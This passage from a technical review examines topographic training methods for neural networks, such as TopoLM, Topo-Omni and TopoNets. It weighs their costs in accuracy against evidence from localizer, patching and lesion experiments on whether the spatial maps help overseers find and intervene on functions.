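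After each layer, AlKhamissi and colleagues inserted a square matrix W, which turns the layer's activations x into positions on the sheet, Wx. A second matrix, the pseudo-inverse of W, turns them back into x for the next layer. For example, if x = (3, 1) and W turns (a, b) into (a + b, b), the sheet contains (4, 1), and the pseudo-inverse restores (3, 1). W starts close to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and the spatial loss gradually reshapes it.

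Because the two matrices cancel out, the sheet can in principle become orderly without changing what the network computes. W can mix the original units as well as reorder them, so a single position on the sheet may become easier or harder to interpret. But W does not help a newly fitted linear probe, and neither does reordering. The fine-tuning may also have changed the rest of the network, so it is unclear how much of the order is due to W alone.

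Topo-Omni was fine-tuned on 4,364 videos captioned by the original Qwen model. Learning to reproduce these captions kept its behaviour close to the original's while the spatial loss arranged the sheet. Topo-Omni scored 43.78% on OmniBench, a test that combines images, sound and text. A twin model with the same fine-tuning but no spatial loss scored 43.70%, and the original scored 43.35%. These differences could easily be due to chance.

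This makes topographic training more practical, because a developer could add a map to a finished model with a modest amount of data instead of accepting the extra loss throughout an expensive training run. The evidence comes from one 3-billion-parameter model, and AlKhamissi and colleagues don't know how the spatial loss would behave with much more training data. OmniBench scores can't be compared with TopoLM's rise in validation loss, so Topo-Omni might still have become slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

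Localizers found regions on the sheet for faces, scenes, speech, language and several other functions. To test the face region, AlKhamissi and colleagues computed the difference between the average activations for faces and for everything else. When they added this difference to 15% of the face-selective units, the model reported faces for nearly all inputs. When they pushed the most selective 10% of units in the opposite direction, face identification fell almost to zero, while recognition of bodies, scenes and objects remained largely intact. Suppressing the body, scene or object regions had little effect on face identification. The model therefore relies on the face units to recognize faces.

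Topo-Omni's advantage over its twin in clustering was large for vision and hearing but much smaller for abstract functions such as language, difficult arithmetic and theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others believe). AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because they trained the sheet on video but used text to locate these functions. Training on text might fix the problem. Most oversight would need that fix, since an overseer is likely to care more about how a model reasons about other people's beliefs than about how it recognizes faces.

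### Explaining the brain

Both models were built mainly for brain research. In EPFL's *A new AI language model that mimics the organization of the brain* (2025), Martin Schrimpf, who heads the laboratory behind them, calls TopoLM "basic research" into why functional clusters form in the brain. The models provide fairly good evidence on that question. Training with a single rule about neighbouring units, and no brain data, produced clusters similar to those found in people. AlKhamissi and colleagues also used Topo-Omni to identify groups of video clips, one of animals and one of natural landscapes, that might activate distinct brain regions. Scans of 83 people watching the clips showed such regions in the prefrontal cortex.

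The layout contributed little to that search. A separate model grouped the clips by meaning, and the algorithm scored each group by the median response difference across all of Topo-Omni's units. Shuffling the units would not change that median. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that a non-topographic version could perform the same search.

EPFL also says that TopoLM's clusters make it "more straightforward" to see how the model represents language. This is plausible, but *TopoLM* did not test whether people or tools find a function faster or more accurately on the map. *Topoformer* also presents topography as an aid to interpretability, but the main dimensions of its map were hard to interpret.

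### Finding the same units without a map

The localizer tests units one at a time and ignores their positions, so it works just as well on an ordinary model. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, 2024) used the same contrast between sentences and non-words to find language units in standard language models, and showed that removing them damaged performance on language tasks. Topo-Omni's twin also had selective units, similar in number and strength but scattered over the sheet. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that localizers allow similar ablations in non-topographic models. They argue that topography makes the target compact, which matters for an electrode in a brain, but software can switch off scattered units as easily as adjacent ones.

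The localizer also has weaknesses. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) suggests that *The LLM Language Network* may have found units with extreme activations rather than a language network, since removing such units can harm a model in general. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested localizers for theory of mind and arithmetic on 11 language models and five vision-language models. Ablating the top-ranked 1% of units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than ablating random units. On one set of mathematics problems, ablating the lowest-ranked units did the most damage. Ablating units from the arithmetic localizer also harmed theory-of-mind performance more than ablating units from the theory-of-mind localizer.

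Localizers for narrower functions have worked better. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), ablating the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical phenomenon reduced performance by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for ablating random units. For theory of mind, Jamaa and colleagues used only ten stories per condition, and for arithmetic they contrasted only easy and hard sums, so better material might improve their results.

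Another remedy is to select units by their effect on the output, since a very active unit may have little effect on it. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranked units by how much a change in each would affect the loss on Chinese or English text. In all 17 models tested, ablating the top units for one language harmed performance in that language more than in the other.

Topographic training has the same weakness because its spatial loss is also based on activations, so an overseer still has to test each cluster by intervening on it. The face experiment did this for Topo-Omni but didn't repeat the intervention on the twin, so it can't show that the map made the units easier to find or the intervention more precise. Ranka and colleagues made such a comparison by using activation patching on topographic and ordinary vision transformers.

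## Smoothing weights and restricting connections on a grid

TDANN and TopoLM measure how alike units are by comparing their activations. Other methods act on the weights, or on which connections exist. One reason to prefer weights is that they better predict whether two units will respond alike to unfamiliar inputs. If two units have incoming weights w₁ and w₂ and the same bias, their activations on any input x differ by at most ‖w₁ − w₂‖ · ‖x‖, where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Units with nearly the same weights therefore respond nearly alike even to inputs unlike anything in the training data. Similar activations during training do not guarantee this, because units with very different weights can respond alike on the training data and differently on a new kind of input.

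This bound covers only what goes into a unit. Two units with identical incoming weights can have opposite outgoing weights and so push the network's output in opposite directions.

### Order from wiring

The interactive topographic network, a model of the part of the visual cortex that recognizes objects, is trained with a penalty on connections within and between its layers. The penalty is larger for longer connections, so units that work together tend to end up close together. *Local lateral connectivity is sufficient for replicating cortex-like topographical organization* (Qian, Dehghani and colleagues, 2024) uses no spatial penalty. Its network blends the output of each convolutional filter with the outputs of the filters beside it. A filter that differs sharply from its neighbours loses much of its effect, so training tends to produce smooth maps.

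*Topoformer* builds the grid into attention. Each token in a transformer has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. An ordinary transformer computes the match by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. In a Topoformer, the entries have positions on a grid, and the model multiplies each key entry by the sum of several neighbouring query entries.

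For example, the ordinary match between the query (2, 1, 0) and the key (1, 3, 2) is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 5. If we arrange the three positions in a ring and add to each query entry the one that follows it, the query becomes (3, 1, 2) and the match becomes 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 10. Neighbouring query entries of 4 and −4 would cancel out, so the model can use its queries fully only if they vary smoothly over the grid. This cancelling also explains why wide neighbourhoods reduce accuracy. In small models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, neighbourhood width accounted for 86% of the variance in accuracy, and wider neighbourhoods did worse.

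This pooling of queries creates order in the queries and keys but not in the values or the output of attention. To order those too, *Topoformer* replaces the matrix that mixes the outputs of attention with one in which each unit draws only on nearby outputs instead of all of them.

An ordinary one-layer model classified 83% of the film reviews correctly, compared with 81% for a model with pooled queries and 75% for one with both changes. The larger experiment trained a 16-layer BERT model, a type that learns by filling in missing words, for 12 hours. The table gives the average score on GLUE.

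| Model | GLUE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT, several attention heads | 78.1 |
| Ordinary BERT, one attention head | 76.9 |
| Topoformer, one attention head | 75.3 |

*Topoformer* presents the last two models as similar in performance. But the design uses a single head to avoid splitting the map, and it scores 2.8 points lower than the usual design with several heads, which a developer would otherwise use.

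The restricted wiring did not make the information easier to extract. Classifiers trained on the keys to distinguish, for instance, sentences about animate and inanimate things were about as accurate on the ordinary model as on the Topoformer. The Topoformer's average activations for the two kinds of sentence also followed nearly the same pattern, with small differences. Its units remained polysemantic, and the grid added a picture of where those differences were.

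### Smooth weights without copied filters

Convolutional networks copy the same filters across the image, which makes smooth maps difficult. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) instead built an all-topographic network in which every unit has its own weights and a smoothness loss penalizes differences between the weights of neighbouring units. They trained it to sort photographs into 565 categories.

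An ordinary convolutional network classified 43.2% of the test images correctly. Without copied filters or the smoothness loss, accuracy was 36.9%. Adding the smoothness loss at the three strengths Lu and colleagues tried lowered accuracy by a further 0.9 to 2.4 points, to between 34.5% and 36.0%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from giving up the copied filters.

The maps had varied units in the middle, where the subject of a photograph usually appears, and large uniform areas towards the edges. When Lu and colleagues shifted all the training images towards the bottom right, the varied region moved with them. They then switched off a quarter of the units, in either the most uniform regions or the most varied ones.

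| Network | Intact | Uniform regions off | Varied regions off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium smoothness | 35.9% | 29.1% | 10.2% |
| Strongest smoothness | 35.7% | 24.5% | 10.1% |
| No smoothness loss | 37.0% | 25.7% | 32.1% |

In the smooth networks, the variety within a region of the map was a good guide to how much its units mattered. In the network without the smoothness loss, the same measure was misleading. Lu and colleagues go too far in describing the units in uniform regions as safe to remove, since removing them reduced the medium network's accuracy by almost a fifth and the smoothest network's by almost a third. The measure also depends on where things are in a picture, and text has no obvious equivalent of a centre and an edge.

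### How TopoNets blur a layer

*TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025) introduced TopoLoss, a smoothness loss that works on both convolutional networks and transformers. It first rearranges a layer's weights into a sheet. Each output unit gets one position, where its incoming weights are stacked. For example, a layer with 3,072 output units and 768 inputs becomes a sheet of 48 × 64 positions, 768 weights deep. This sheet is also a stack of 768 flat maps, each containing the weights from one input to all the output units. In a convolutional layer, each filter gets a position.

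The second step is to blur every map. The procedure shrinks the map to a third of its height and width, then stretches it back to full size. Fine detail disappears and broad patterns survive. The loss is

L_topo = −(1/N) · Σᵢ (Cᵢ · Cᵢ′) / (‖Cᵢ‖ ‖Cᵢ′‖)

where Cᵢ is one map, Cᵢ′ is its blurred copy and N is the number of maps. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 when they have the same pattern and 0 when they have nothing in common. The total loss is

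L_total = L_training + τ · L_topo

where τ sets the strength of the topographic pressure.

Suppose a row of six units has weights (2, 2, 2, −1, −1, −1) from one input. Averaging each group of three gives (2, −1), and copying each average three times restores the original row, so the similarity is 1. If the same weights alternate, as (2, −1, 2, −1, 2, −1), the averages are 1 and 0 and the blurred row is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The similarity is then 3/(√15 × √3), or about 0.45. Training with TopoLoss favours the first arrangement. A layer in which all units had the same weights would also have a similarity of 1 but would be nearly useless, so τ must be low enough that the original task prevents this.

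Deb and colleagues compare the blur to the way a developing brain discards weak connections, although TopoLoss removes no weights. In their language models, they applied TopoLoss to the weights leading into each MLP's hidden units, because earlier research suggests that MLPs store much of a model's factual knowledge. This choice is convenient for oversight because TopoLM's grid leaves these units out.

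### What TopoNets lose in accuracy

Deb and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18, the image network used for TDANN, at six values of τ from 0.5 to 50. They compared these with earlier topographic versions of ResNet-18, including one that used Qian and colleagues' blending, by how much accuracy each lost relative to an ordinary network.

| Network | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| TopoNet, 8 places topographic | 3% |
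| TDANN, 8 places topographic | 6% |
| TopoNet, all 19 convolutional layers in its blocks topographic | 7% |
| TopoNet, τ = 50 | 25% |
| Network with lateral blending | 41% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because both networks are topographic in similar places, though TDANN learned without labels and the TopoNet learned to name objects, so the comparison is still imperfect. Deb and colleagues also give TDANN's drop as 5% in their appendix, which is closer to the 4.6 percentage points that Margalit and colleagues measured. They don't specify whether the largest drops in the table are percentage points or proportions of the original accuracy.

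A TopoNet version of ResNet-50 with τ = 1 was about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18, which has fewer than half as many parameters. A developer could make up for the accuracy lost to topography by using a bigger network, but this would require more computation.

Deb and colleagues also trained two kinds of language model with about 125 million parameters, GPT-Neo on Wikipedia and NanoGPT on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. Scores on BLiMP, the test of grammatical judgement, were comparable to the ordinary model's for GPT-Neo and slightly lower for NanoGPT, and they fell slightly as τ increased. These results are encouraging, but BLiMP covers only grammar. GPT-Neo's perplexity on general web text rose with τ from 5 upwards, so a model can get worse at predicting text while keeping its grammar.

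They also fine-tuned the NanoGPT models on Shakespeare and on Python code with LoRA, a technique that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The topographic models' loss fell by more than the ordinary model's (on Shakespeare, by 0.40 to 0.42 against 0.36). A larger improvement doesn't necessarily mean a better final model, because a model that starts out worse has more room to improve. For an overseer, it matters more that the additional matrices were in the attention layers, so the MLP weights that form the map didn't change, although the activations on the map may have changed with their inputs.

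### Effective dimensionality

Effective dimensionality, which roughly halved in TDANN's late layer, is the usual measure of how much units duplicate one another. An analyst splits the variation in a layer's activations into independent directions and records the variance vᵢ along each. The effective dimensionality is

(Σᵢ vᵢ)² / Σᵢ vᵢ²

Four directions with equal variance give 4²/4 = 4. If one direction has all the variance, the result is 1, however many units the layer contains. Two directions with variances of 3 and 1 give 16/10 = 1.6, because the second contributes little.

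Topographic networks usually have a lower effective dimensionality than ordinary ones, but they are also usually less accurate, so either the topography or the poorer learning could explain the lower dimensionality. Deb and colleagues tested this by comparing networks that differed in topography and performance. They measured topography as smoothness, the difference between the highest and lowest values on a curve of correlation against distance. Effective dimensionality correlated strongly with smoothness (−0.85 in the vision networks and −0.96 in the language models), but its correlations with performance (0.64 and 0.37) were not statistically significant.

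The paper concludes that topography, not performance, is the cause. The evidence favours topography, but it comes from fewer than ten networks of each kind, and a correlation of 0.64 in such a small sample could easily reflect a real relationship. The pattern also isn't uniform, since effective dimensionality in the GPT-Neo models rose between the ordinary model and τ = 1, then fell from τ = 5 onwards.

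Reordering the units can't change effective dimensionality, so TopoLoss must alter what the layer represents.

### Pruning and shrinking the sheet

Deb and colleagues also pruned TopoNets by setting the smallest weights, up to 80% of the total, to zero. TopoNets lost less performance than ordinary networks in both vision and language. Like the drop in effective dimensionality, this resilience can't come from the layout alone.

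In the second test, they made the sheet smaller. To cut a layer's weights by a factor of n, they divided the sheet's height and width by √n and merged neighbouring units. The layer then computes outputs only for the remaining positions and stretches the result back to full size for the rest of the network. Cutting the treated layers by 80% reduced GPT-Neo from 125.6 million to 102.3 million parameters, or by 19%. The most topographic models kept most of their performance, but the accuracy of convolutional networks dropped to zero.

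The 23.3 million parameters removed are 80% of about 29 million, so the treated layers contain less than a quarter of the model. The result is also close to what TopoLoss trains for, because the loss rewards a sheet for resembling a shrunken and stretched copy of itself, and the test replaces the sheet with such a copy. In an ordinary network, neighbours on the sheet are unrelated, so merging them mixes weights that have nothing in common. A stricter comparison would first reorder the ordinary network's units to put the most similar ones side by side, which wouldn't change its output, and then shrink it.

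The duplication that makes a TopoNet easy to shrink also makes it harder to test what its units do. Switching off one unit may have little effect because its neighbors compute nearly the same thing. An overseer would have to switch off the whole patch of similar units, and would need to know how far it extends.

The language maps contain recognizable clusters of units. Deb and colleagues swapped words in GPT-Neo's input and measured how far back a swap could be and still affect each unit. Units in some clusters responded only to the last few words, units in others responded to words much further back, and a third kind of cluster fitted neither description. *TopoNets* concludes that topography makes models more interpretable, but its experiments don't test whether the map helps anyone find a function or change it.

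### Similar weights or similar activations

In *Improved robustness and functional localization in topographic CNNs through weight similarity*, Truong and Hasson (2025) compared the two kinds of constraint directly. They trained small image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Each network's second-to-last layer had 121 units arranged on an 11 × 11 grid. One penalty was the average distance ‖w₁ − w₂‖ between the incoming weights of immediate neighbours. The other was 1 − r, where r is the correlation between neighbours' activations. They trained ten networks at each of six strengths of each penalty, and ten with neither penalty.

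Ordinary networks classified 78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The activation penalty lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point, and the weight penalty lowered it by between one and four. On MNIST, where ordinary networks reached about 97%, the strongest penalties lowered accuracy by up to two points, while the weight penalty at its weakest setting raised it slightly.

Only the weight penalty produced a smooth map. With the activation penalty, strongly and weakly active units alternated in stripes, and the map was less smooth than a random arrangement. Some pairs of units became almost perfectly correlated, which lowered the average penalty, while the rest stayed nearly unrelated. The weight penalty even produced higher correlations between neighbours' activations than the activation penalty, which was designed to increase them. When Truong and Hasson instead compared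 all pairs of units, near and far, the maps looked very different and the grouping was stronger. TDANN and TopoLM also compare pairs at various distances, which may be why their activation-based losses produce smooth maps.

To test robustness, Truong and Hasson added random noise to the weights between the grid and the final layer. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 5–10% with the weight penalty and 10–20% with the activation penalty. On CIFAR-10, it fell on average twice as much with the activation penalty as with the weight penalty. The networks with the weight penalty also did better than the ordinary ones.

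Some of this advantage may not come from the layout. The network can reduce the distance between neighbours' weights by shrinking all the weights into the grid, then compensate by enlarging the weights out of it. A fixed amount of noise then does less damage because it is smaller relative to those enlarged weights. The activation penalty doesn't favour this rescaling, because scaling down all activations leaves their correlations unchanged. Testing with noise proportional to the size of the weights would distinguish the effect of layout from the effect of rescaling.

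The evidence on noisy images is less consistent. In the 2025 experiments, networks with the weight penalty usually coped better than those with the activation penalty on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they did so only under heavy noise. They matched or beat the ordinary networks mainly at the strongest setting. In *Beyond topography*, the journal version from July 2026, Truong and Hasson report that both penalties generally improve robustness to degraded images, and that the activation penalty does so more. The weight penalty's advantage against noisy weights held up. The journal version adds a larger network, in which topographic training improved resistance to adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to cause a mistake).

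The weight penalty made the units less selective. Truong and Hasson found that units output zero far less often in networks trained with the penalty than in the others. They interpret this as better use of the units, since each one responds to more of the images. Someone trying to read the network would probably prefer more selective units, because a unit that is rarely active is easier to associate with one feature. The pruning tests on TopoNets suggest that many weights are close to zero, which doesn't contradict this result, because a unit with many such weights can still be active most of the time.

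### Whether the cost stays small in larger models

Deb and colleagues write that they "do not anticipate any challenges" in applying TopoLoss to more complex architectures. This is plausible for computing time. Blurring handles each weight a few times per training step, whereas ordinary training uses each weight for every token in a batch, which can contain millions of tokens for a large language model. Deb and colleagues report an overhead of 1–2%. TopoLoss also avoids the hundreds of thousands of pairwise comparisons per layer that TopoLM's full spatial loss would require.

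The effect on ability is much harder to predict. Deb and colleagues' language models are all about the same size, so we can't tell from them whether the loss of ability grows or shrinks as models get larger. Training NanoGPT on 10 billion tokens instead of 1 billion did not widen the gap on BLiMP, but this changed the amount of data, not the size of the model. In vision, the topographic ResNet-50s did better than the topographic ResNet-18s at a similar smoothness. But ordinary ResNet-50s also do better than ordinary ResNet-18s, so this doesn't establish that topography reduces ability less in larger models.

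Choosing τ is also difficult. Deb and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand how it interacts with performance and with the complexity of the data. They could train a small network at six values of τ and pick a good one, but a developer could hardly repeat a frontier training run six times, and would have to choose τ on small models and hope that the same value suits a large one.

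The other methods have had even less testing at scale. At the time of *TopoNets*, neither the interactive topographic network nor the all-topographic network had been trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of over a million photographs. No published language model with more than a billion parameters seems to have been topographic from the start of training. Topo-Omni has about 3 billion parameters, but it became topographic only through fine-tuning. The Qwen model whose units Nordfors mapped has 27 billion, more than 200 times as many as the largest TopoNet.

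## Tests of whether topographic training makes functions easier to find

Topographic training has drawbacks, so a developer has little reason to use it unless the map helps someone find a function or intervene on it. Ranka and colleagues tested for these benefits in an audit they presented at a 2026 machine-learning workshop. They used vision transformers, which cut a picture into small squares and treat each one as a token. They trained some with topographic pressure and some without, then applied the same interpretability tools to both.

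### How the audit worked

The main network has 12 blocks, and they trained it on ImageNet-100, a set of about 127,000 photographs in 100 classes. The loss was

L = L_class + α · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

where L_class is the ordinary classification loss, wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights of two units next to each other on a 16 × 24 grid, and the sum covers all such pairs. They used three strengths, α = 0 (an ordinary network), 0.1 and 1, and trained three networks at each strength from different random parameters.

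Ranka and colleagues call this penalty TopoLoss, but it differs from the TopoLoss used in TopoNets. The TopoNets version compares maps of weights with blurred copies of those maps and ignores the weights' overall size. Ranka and colleagues' penalty also acts on the output of attention, whereas Deb and colleagues' language models have their maps in the MLPs. The audit is therefore evidence about smoothness penalties in general more than about TopoNets.

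The central test used activation patching in the sixth block. For each of 20 classes, Ranka and colleagues picked the 16 of 384 units that were most active on pictures of that class. They copied those units' activations from a picture of the class into a run on a picture of something else and measured how much the network's output score changed. They repeated this with 16 random units and divided the first result by the second. For one class in one of the strongly topographic networks, the active units changed the score by 1.28 and the random ones by 0.34, a ratio of 3.77.

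The table gives the averages. Its last column is the average distance in grid positions between the 16 active units. For 16 units chosen at random, this distance would be 10.62.

| Strength (α) | Accuracy | Patching ratio | Distance between active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2% | 1.68 | 10.60 |
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 2.27 | 10.53 |
| 1 | 59.6% | 2.79 | 9.95 |

The ordinary networks had a ratio of 1.68, presumably because very active units tend to have more influence than random ones in any network. Strong topographic pressure raised the ratio by about two thirds, to the paper's headline figure of 2.79. Weak pressure raised it by about a third with no loss of accuracy, so poorer learning can't fully explain the increase.

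It is less certain that the effect would recur in new networks. The paper gives p < 0.0001, but that calculation treats 60 combinations of class and network as independent, although they come from only three networks per strength. When Ranka and colleagues compared the averages of whole networks, they got p = 0.082, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A test on three networks can detect only a very large or very consistent effect, so this result is not strong evidence against the effect. The three strongly topographic networks had average ratios of 2.53, 2.89 and 2.97, so no single network produced the effect. Training ten networks per setting, as Truong and Hasson did, would give a much clearer answer.

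A smaller network with four blocks showed no comparable effect. Its ratio was 1.19 without topographic pressure, 1.42 at α = 0.1 and 1.12 at α = 1, but each figure comes from a single network. Ranka and colleagues suggest that four blocks may be too few for the effect to develop, but the two designs also differ in width, accuracy and length of training.

### The active units were not a region

Ranka and colleagues call their sets of 16 units topographic clusters, but they chose the units by activation, not position. At the strongest setting, the units were 6.1% closer together than in the ordinary networks. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is very small. The units were still 9.9 places apart on average, compared with 2.1 for 16 units in a 4 × 4 block. An overseer looking at the map would see them scattered over most of the sheet.

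Weak pressure barely moved the units (0.7%, well within chance), yet it accounted for more than half of the rise in the patching ratio. So something other than the units moving closer together must have caused most of that rise.

Topographic training may make the most active units even more active. A copied activation usually has a bigger effect on later layers when it differs more from the one it replaces. A fairer control would use random units whose activations change by the same total amount.

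Duplication could also raise the ratio. Suppose each of 16 units can move a score by 0.1. If each pushes it up or down at random, the typical total is about 0.4 (√16 × 0.1). If the units are near-copies that all push the same way, the total is 1.6. The topographic networks did contain more duplication. The number of independent directions that account for 95% of the variation in activations fell from 167 to 158 under weak pressure and to 142 under strong pressure. If duplication explains the higher ratio, an overseer could influence a class more strongly through the same number of units, which might be useful, but would have no better idea where to find them.

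The test also falls short of what an overseer would need. It averages the absolute change in the score, so a patch that makes the class less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely. Even when the average is large, the network's answer may not have changed. The audit has no ablation test, so we don't know whether the network needs these units to recognize the class or what else it would lose without them.

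### Selectivity and sparse features

Ranka and colleagues scored how selective each unit was as

M = (H_max − H) / H_max

where H is the entropy of the unit's activity over the 100 classes, which is higher when the activity is more evenly spread, and H_max is the highest possible entropy. A unit that is active for one class scores 1, and a unit that is equally active for all 100 scores 0. Equal activity for ten classes gives 0.5. The average was about 0.235 at every strength, the score of a unit that is equally active for 34 classes. About one unit in 384 scored above 0.5 in the ordinary networks and about three did in the strongly topographic ones, but none of the differences in selectivity was statistically significant.

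This score would miss a unit that responds to a single texture or body part found in many classes, so the units may have become clearer without the audit detecting it. Ranka and colleagues go further and conclude that scores for single units fail to capture a real gain in interpretability in groups of units. That conclusion holds only if the patching ratio measures interpretability, but larger activations or more duplication could raise the ratio without making the network easier to understand.

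The evidence on superposition is harder to interpret. Sparse autoencoders used an average of 1,274 features per token on the ordinary networks, 1,306 under weak pressure and 1,134 under strong pressure. But Ranka and colleagues describe an autoencoder that keeps only the 32 strongest of its 2,048 features, so it could never have more than 32 active. The counts may instead come from an autoencoder with a penalty and no fixed limit, since the appendix describes one with 1,536 features and similar counts. Either way, an autoencoder that uses more than half of its features at once has not broken the activations down into a few recognizable parts, so the lower count under strong pressure is weak evidence of less superposition.

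Accuracy alone explains 72% of the variation in these counts. Two of the three strongly topographic networks used fewer features than their accuracy would predict, and the third used more. A better comparison would be with ordinary networks trained only until they reached 59.6% accuracy.

### Stimulating and lesioning regions

Neuroscientists have tested topographic vision models by disturbing whole regions, because that is how they intervene on brains. An electrode or an injected drug affects whatever tissue is nearby, so a model needs positions to predict the result. Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects*, simulated such interventions on a TDANN. In the version for electrodes, the change in a unit's activity is

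Δr = s · exp(−d/λ)

where s is the change at the electrode, d is the unit's distance from it and λ is a length that increases with the current. A unit at distance λ receives 37% of the full effect, and one at twice that distance receives 14%. They set the size and spread of each simulated intervention from recordings of neurons, without fitting them to the behaviour they wanted to predict.

They then compared the TDANN with five findings from experiments on monkeys. Researchers in those experiments stimulated or suppressed parts of the inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognizing objects, and observed changes in how the animals recognized objects, identified faces or judged the sex of a face. The TDANN reproduced the main qualitative result of all five. It reproduced only one when its units were in random positions.

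A local intervention on a random layout affects units with unrelated functions, so this control was likely to fail. It shows that position matters when an intervention can only target a location, as in a brain but not in software. Topographic training may not be necessary, because sorting an ordinary network's units by similarity after training might work as well.

*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) used TDANNs to plan experiments on two macaques with electrodes in the same part of the brain. The researchers matched places on the model's sheet to electrodes by comparing responses to the same pictures. For each candidate electrode, they generated a series of seven pictures that gradually changed in a way the site was sensitive to. On each trial, the monkey saw one picture and chose which end of the series it resembled more.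 The researchers stimulated the site on half the trials. The model predicted which sites and pictures would produce the largest shift in the monkey's choices.

In the first experiment, the predicted and actual shifts were correlated (0.58 and 0.53 in the two animals), but the actual shifts were not reliably above zero overall. The second experiment, on nine sites in one monkey, produced a reliable shift in the intended direction (p = 0.043), but the model no longer predicted which sites would work best. An earlier preprint with the same title, by Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), gives a correlation of only 0.09 for this experiment. Mehrer and colleagues blame the declining signal from the implants, which they have since removed.

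They also trained a matching network without the spatial loss. It predicted the first monkey's neural activity about as well as the topographic networks did, but they didn't use it to plan stimulation. They didn't test randomly chosen sites either, and they left it to future work to determine whether topography matters. The experiments therefore provide some evidence that a topographic model can guide stimulation, but none that it does so better than a non-topographic one.

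The interactive topographic network has separate regions for faces, objects and scenes, and lesioning it offers a more useful comparison for oversight. Switching off a circle of units around the centre of one region, a fifth of the layer, did the most damage to the matching type of recognition but also harmed the other two. Switching off the same number of the most selective units, wherever they were, did less damage to all three types, including the intended one. Some of the wider damage from the circular lesions probably came from units inside the circle that had other functions. A region's boundary on the map was therefore only an approximate guide to which units performed its type of recognition.

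Lu and colleagues compared lesions in networks trained with a smoothness loss and in a matched network trained without it. The map indicated which units mattered most only in the smooth networks. They confirmed this with a network trained on shifted photographs. Switching off its most varied regions cut accuracy from 25% to 3.5%, while switching off its most uniform regions cut accuracy only to 22.1%. They measured accuracy over all categories, so the map identified units that were important in general, not the location of a particular function.

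### How well ordinary networks do

Functions can be easy to find and disturb in a network without a topographic map. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained an ordinary AlexNet without labels. They used a localizer to find units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words, then fitted a classifier to the network's output to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The correct category was among the classifier's top five guesses 61.5% of the time.

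When Prince and colleagues switched off the face units throughout the network, accuracy on the ten worst-affected categories fell by 53 percentage points. Switching off the scene units instead barely changed accuracy on those ten categories, which rose by 2.4 points. Switching off random groups of the same size had no such selective effect. The more a category activated a group of units, the more accuracy on that category tended to fall when they switched the group off (the average correlation between activation and change in accuracy was −0.57). Activation was thus a better guide to function here than in Jamaa and colleagues' tests of arithmetic and theory-of-mind localizers.

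The worst-affected categories included several breeds of dog, as well as seat belts and cradles, which often appear in photographs with people. An overseer who removed the "face" units to stop the network from recognizing people would also have made it worse at recognizing dogs. A map would not reveal this overlap unless someone had thought to test the network on dogs.

Lesions can also have distinct effects in ordinary language models. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) describes disabling 2% of a model's components, chosen for their association with one of two human language disorders. With lesions for Broca's aphasia, in which speech becomes halting, the model answered a simple greeting with very short or repetitive replies. With lesions for Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense, its replies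 were empty or irrelevant. Random lesions of the same size left the replies largely coherent. This example covers only one prompt. Choosing which components to disable did not require a spatial layout. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), the removed parameters were spread across all layers so that damage to one critical layer could not explain the results.

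Lesion results are also easy to overinterpret. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) warns that removing part of a model can put it into states that never occurred in training, so the resulting errors may not reveal what the part normally does. It also cites 1993 work by David Plaut and Tim Shallice, who damaged small networks and found crossed deficits, meaning that one lesion mainly harmed one ability and another lesion mainly harmed a second. Their networks had no separate modules for the two abilities, so crossed deficits in a topographic network wouldn't prove that its regions are modules.

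### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published the experiment most relevant to oversight. Researchers would locate a safety-relevant function, such as refusing dangerous requests, in a topographic language model, ablate the region responsible, and compare the result with the best equivalent ablation in a matched ordinary model. TopoLM identifies its clusters from differences in response, and *Topoformer* interprets its map with eight tests of meaning and grammar and a comparison with human brains. Topo-Omni comes closest, because it has language regions and an ordinary counterpart, but its main intervention involved faces and was not applied to the counterpart.

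A reasonable first test would compare Topo-Omni with its twin. A researcher could switch off a compact patch on Topo-Omni's sheet and the same number of units in the twin, chosen by a localizer. To justify the topographic training, switching off the patch would have to remove more of the function or do less damage to everything else. The researcher should also use the localizer to choose units in Topo-Omni, ignoring their positions on the sheet. If switching off those units worked as well as switching off the patch, any advantage over the twin would come from changes in the activations and not from the layout.

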